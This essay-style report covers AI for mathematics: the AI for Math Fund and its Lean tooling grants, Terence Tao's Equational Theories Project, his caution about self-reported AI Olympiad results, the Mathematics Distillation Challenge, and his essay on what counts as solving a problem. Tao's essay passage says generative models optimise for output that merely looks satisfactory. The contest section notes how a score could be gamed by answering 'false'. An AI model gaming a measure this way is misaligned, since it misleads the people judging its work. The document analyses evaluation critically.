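In *AI for Math fund*, a post on the Lean forum on launch day, the Lean developer Kim Morrison (2024) hoped that the money would go to practical tools that many people would use, not to "research notes about tools that aren't usable in practice". Morrison's wish list of missing infrastructure included a standard way for Lean to communicate with language models, a command to formalize a sentence, better software for finding counterexamples, and "premise selection", which means picking out the library results that might help with a proof.

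Jason Rute, who had built such tools, agreed and explained why they often disappoint. A premise selector has to be fast and inexpensive to run, cope with a library that changes constantly, and work with recent versions of Lean. Solving the machine-learning problem meets only some of these requirements. Shreyas Srinivas blamed academic hiring, in which people get little credit for building tools, and asked who would maintain them once a grant had ended.

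The fund seems to have taken much of this advice. Its grants support tools, including the links to the LMFDB and Macaulay2 and the planned assistants for Isabelle, as well as documentation of Mathlib. The closest match to an item on Morrison's list may be a project at EPFL in Lausanne. *Advancing Mathematics with AI* (2025) describes it as open-source software that would translate entire research papers into Lean. Few of the humbler items, such as a replacement for the ageing program that lets other software send commands to Lean, are recognisable in the titles of the winning projects, although the projects may include such work without mentioning it in their titles.

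Other grants are closer to ordinary research. One at Imperial College London aims to stop language models from writing invalid Lean by blocking any continuation that would break Lean's grammar as the model generates text. This solves only part of the problem, since a grammatical statement can still misrepresent the theorem, as Buzzard's team found. Imperial's *AI for Math Summer Fellowship* asked a visiting student to contribute documented open-source code, a set of benchmarks and a draft for a leading AI conference. Morrison might welcome the code more than the conference draft.

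*Pythagoras-Prover*, on training models to write Lean proofs efficiently, came out in June 2026, and *LeanFlow*, on automatic formalization, followed in July. Both acknowledge the fund's support, and Viktor Kunčak, one of the Lausanne grant's leaders, supervised *LeanFlow*. Birkbeck also co-organised a workshop that July on connecting Lean and the LMFDB. *Second derivatives of p-adic L-functions and the Shafarevich–Tate group* (2026) credits a conversation there with prompting its research.

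Use by outsiders is easiest to show for the dataset AnnalsChallenge. Morrison added it to LeanEval, where at least five systems have competed on it. It is too early to judge outside use of the software. The fund announced the grants in September 2025 and they can last two years, so some teams may not finish until late 2027.

Srinivas's question about maintenance still has only a partial answer. The fund requires teams to share their work, but open code soon stops working if nobody updates it for new versions of Lean. In 2025, Alex Gerko separately gave $10 million to two related projects, including the Mathlib Initiative, which hires professional reviewers for the library. Definitions that grantees contribute to Mathlib, as Buzzard's team did, should therefore be maintained. A stand-alone tool will need its own maintainer, and the fund has announced no money specifically for that.

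## What Tao said in 2025 and 2026 about AI tools for mathematics

In his launch statements, Tao said he hoped that the AIMO Prize would help people compare methods and that the AI for Math Fund would help mathematicians collaborate. He said much more about comparing methods and about collaboration in 2025 and 2026, but usually in connection with other projects. He mentions neither the prize nor the fund in his posts about the 2025 IMO, his launch post for the *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026) or his essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). The essay's seven examples of useful new infrastructure include neither, though Tao meant them only as a sample.

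If Tao linked these views to the fund, he most likely did so in *Is Math the Next AI Frontier?*, a conversation with him that Renaissance Philanthropy published on 26 September 2025, nine days after it announced the first grants.

### Collaboration among strangers

On a panel in November 2014, Tao said that mathematicians might one day work on projects with hundreds of others, and that computers might check the results instead of human referees. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026), this met with more disbelief than another panellist's remark that we are probably not real.

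The main obstacle is trust, because an error in one person's part can ruin the whole proof. Mathematicians usually work in groups of fewer than ten and check one another's arguments, so every newcomer makes more work for the others. The Polymath projects, which invited anyone online to help with a research problem, still needed human moderators to review and combine the contributions.

A proof assistant can do most of this checking. Organisers split a problem into small parts and post them publicly. Each contributor claims a part and writes its proof in Lean. The software accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to know whether the contributor is a professor or a hobbyist.

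Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to try this out. It concerns laws that an operation on pairs of things may obey, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x. The goal was to determine, for every ordered pair of the 4,694 simplest laws, whether the first implies the second. For example, the commutative law does not imply the associative law, because averaging two numbers is commutative but not associative. Averaging 0 with 0 and then the result with 4 gives 2, but averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

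There are 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 such questions. More than fifty people had settled all of them by 14 April 2025, as Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project*. They used shortcuts to deduce every answer from 10,657 proved implications and 586,925 refutations. For example, if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, then the first implies the third. The hardest case took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

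Much of the management was also automated. A script limited each task to one person at a time, and several programs checked each finished proof while people reviewed the submission. Tao had kept track of who had claimed each task by hand in an earlier project. The project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted the automated system.

Contributors still have to trust that each formal statement means what its author intended, because Lean cannot check this. Buzzard's team later had the same problem in AnnalsChallenge. Contributors also have to trust the programs outside Lean that deduced the remaining answers from the proved ones, because Lean did not check that last step.

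The project also suited this way of working unusually well because the organisers chose a problem that split easily, required little advanced mathematics and had questions at every level of difficulty. Many research problems instead depend on one hard idea that nobody knows how to divide up.

Before the advances of 2026, language models contributed less to the project than some participants had hoped. They mostly helped write code for its visual tools, while older automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by fixed logical rules, were much better at the task. *Special Projects*, from IPAM, a mathematics institute at UCLA, lists AI among the advances that now make it possible to formalize whole subfields. In May 2026 Tao presented an experiment of this kind in number theory, *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network* (2026), which tests whether automatic formalization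 can organize results on a larger scale than a single paper.

### Comparing AI systems at the Olympiad

When OpenAI and Google reported gold-level IMO scores in July 2025, Tao posted an argument about how to interpret such results. The blog post *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reproduces it in full.

He began by rejecting the idea that a task is simply within AI's ability or beyond it. Capability can vary by several orders of magnitude, he wrote, depending on the resources and help a system gets and how people report its results. To illustrate this, he imagined changing the rules for a team of six IMO students and their leader:

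- The students get several days for each question, not four and a half hours for three.
- The leader rewrites the questions in a form that they find easier.
- They can use calculators, textbooks, proof assistants or the internet.
- All six work on the same problem together.
- The leader steers them toward promising approaches.
- All six write solutions, and the leader submits only the best.
- If nobody finds a satisfactory solution, the leader quietly withdraws the team.

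The students still produce every solution, but a team that could not count on bronze under the normal rules might reliably reach gold under some of these. If each of the six students independently has a 20% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. A leader who can recognise and select the correct solution can therefore get a much better result without any change in the students' ability.

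Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI systems, or between AI and students, unless they come from a controlled test whose conditions the competing teams did not choose. He would not comment on self-reported results if the developers had not disclosed their method before the competition. He later added that he was not referring to any single result. In his previous post, he had hoped for a controlled test of AI by the following year's IMO.

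Several of his changes have counterparts in real tests. Google gave its 2025 system a collection of good solutions and some general hints, and let it pursue several ideas in parallel. Models often write several solutions and pick the strongest, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*.

The blogger who reproduced Tao's argument disagreed with it. The blogger accepted the objections as valid but compared them to "grading the horse's grammar" when the news is that the horse can talk. The blogger argued that almost any high-school student would still score zero with nearly all of Tao's changes in place. Running many attempts at once also seemed fair to the blogger, since AI systems can do the same in ordinary use. The blogger thought the details mattered mainly for comparing models of similar ability.

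This is a good reply on whether AI had become very good at Olympiad problems, but a poor one on which method works better, because the systems compared for that purpose are usually of similar ability. The reply also relies on the systems having had no internet access or outside tools, and the author was taking OpenAI's word for many details. Tao doesn't seem to have responded.

He made a related complaint in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. Companies announce successes but not failures, he wrote, and often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help. The one set of recent results he cited was from First Proof, an independent project that tests AI on research problems whose solutions have never been online. In its second round, experts refereed the answers of four AI systems to ten problems, and seven problems received at least one passing solution. The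 cost was typically tens to hundreds of dollars a problem. (Seven is the combined total for all four systems, so it says little about any one of them. Tao's point about selection applies here too.)

### The Distillation Challenge

In March 2026, Tao and the mathematician Damek Davis found another use for the 22 million answers, the Mathematics Distillation Challenge. It runs on the competition site of the SAIR Foundation, an organization for science and AI research that Tao co-founded.

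One sample question supposes that x * (y * z) = (z * w) * w for all x, y, z and w. Must x * (y * x) = (x * y) * z also hold? It need not. Take five elements a, b, c, d and p, with a * b = p, p * a = d and every other product equal to c. Both sides of the first equation are then always c. But if x and z are a and y is b, the second equation fails:

a * (b * a) = a * c = c, whereas (a * b) * a = p * a = d.

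Leading models answer such questions with about 95% accuracy, according to SAIR. Small open models score about 50%, no better than chance. Entrants in the first stage had to write a "cheat sheet" of at most 10 kilobytes for the small models. Early examples raised the score to between 55% and 60%. Entrants could practise on 1,200 public problems, and the organisers planned to judge the submissions on hidden ones.

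Tao wanted more from the contest than a high score on its leaderboard. He complained that the leading models are expensive and that it is hard to see where their answers come from. Entrants had to put whatever helped into a short text that people can read, and could not win by using a stronger model. Tao hoped the winning texts would capture the most productive techniques, perhaps including some that work on other kinds of problem.

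A good score doesn't guarantee this. About 63% of the project's implications are false, so on a random sample, a cheat sheet containing only the instruction "answer false" would score about 63% without teaching anyone anything. Equal numbers of true and false questions would remove that advantage, though other shortcuts might remain. The second stage is a better safeguard because entrants must supply a proof or a counterexample in Lean. Tao later reported that the first stage had produced several effective cheat sheets. It is still unclear whether their techniques are useful elsewhere in mathematics.

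### What counts as solving a problem

Tao's August 2026 essay, which grew out of a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, is mostly about what can go wrong when people optimise for a score. He asks readers to assume that AI will soon handle a reasonable share of research tasks at a reasonable cost, and asks what mathematicians want from research.

He argues that their goals tended to advance together in the past. Someone who solved a hard problem often invented a technique that other people then studied, taught and found uses for. Mathematicians could therefore treat solved problems as a rough measure of overall progress. But a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Tao expects AI to make this worse because generative models optimise for output that looks satisfactory, and AI companies have a financial incentive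 to pursue results they can advertise.

He then considers several definitions of success. Counting solutions would reward wrong proofs too. Requiring verification excludes those but still allows correct proofs that nobody understands. The Erdős problems database, a website of open problems, already had dozens of AI-generated submissions, and no expert had offered to vouch for a substantial number of them.

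Tao thinks AI can polish a proof too much, though clear writing helps. In a human-written proof, readers can tell where the difficulty is from an author's apology or an unusually careful lemma. If every step looks equally easy, they may finish the proof without learning much. Even a well-explained proof contributes little until other mathematicians absorb it into their own work, and eventually into textbooks.

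According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao said in the lecture that AI is already fairly good at producing and checking proofs. Because the later stages still depend on people, he expects proofs to pile up there. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for solving a problem first and more for explaining, refereeing and organising results. He would let AI filter out poor submissions, but he doesn't think journals can do without human referees.

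His stricter rule of thumb for publication is that authors should not publish a result, even one with a software-verified proof, unless they can show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper credit to earlier work. The rule allows authors to use AI, and Tao disclosed that he had used it for literature search, diagrams and some of the text in the essay.

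The rule has a drawback. A verified theorem can be useful to someone who needs only the statement, and if its authors keep it to themselves, other people may spend years on a problem that is already solved. Tao also lists a registry of formalized proofs among his examples of useful infrastructure, so he may not want such results withheld altogether. The argument for the rule is that somebody has to do the work of understanding a proof, and authors who skip it leave it to unpaid referees.

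### The supply of open problems

In September 2026 Tao repeated a recent warning that good open problems were being mined "in a non-renewable fashion" and might become scarce. He added a newer worry, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that even a rumour of someone working on a problem could now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it first. Tao feared that researchers would stop sharing promising ideas, which would reverse "centuries of traditions of open science".

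His own project had already provided a small example of how a quick answer can keep people from finding a more interesting one. Its members developed a sophisticated theory for one of the laws, and finite counterexamples later made it unnecessary. Bolan and colleagues write that the members would not have found the theory if they had found the counterexamples first.

On 6 October, about four weeks after Willison quoted this passage, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The release shows how fast AI can work through existing problems, but not that good ones are running out, since solutions can also raise new questions. The Equational Theories Project, for example, ended with a list of ten new questions. Its members could write that list because they had spent months working through the old ones, and perhaps few people will do the same for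 hundreds of papers released on one day.

The threat to openness may be more serious for the kind of collaboration Tao wants. More than fifty people were able to divide up the work of the Equational Theories Project because anyone could see which questions were still open. Now, someone with enough computing power could also use a public list like that to solve all the questions first.
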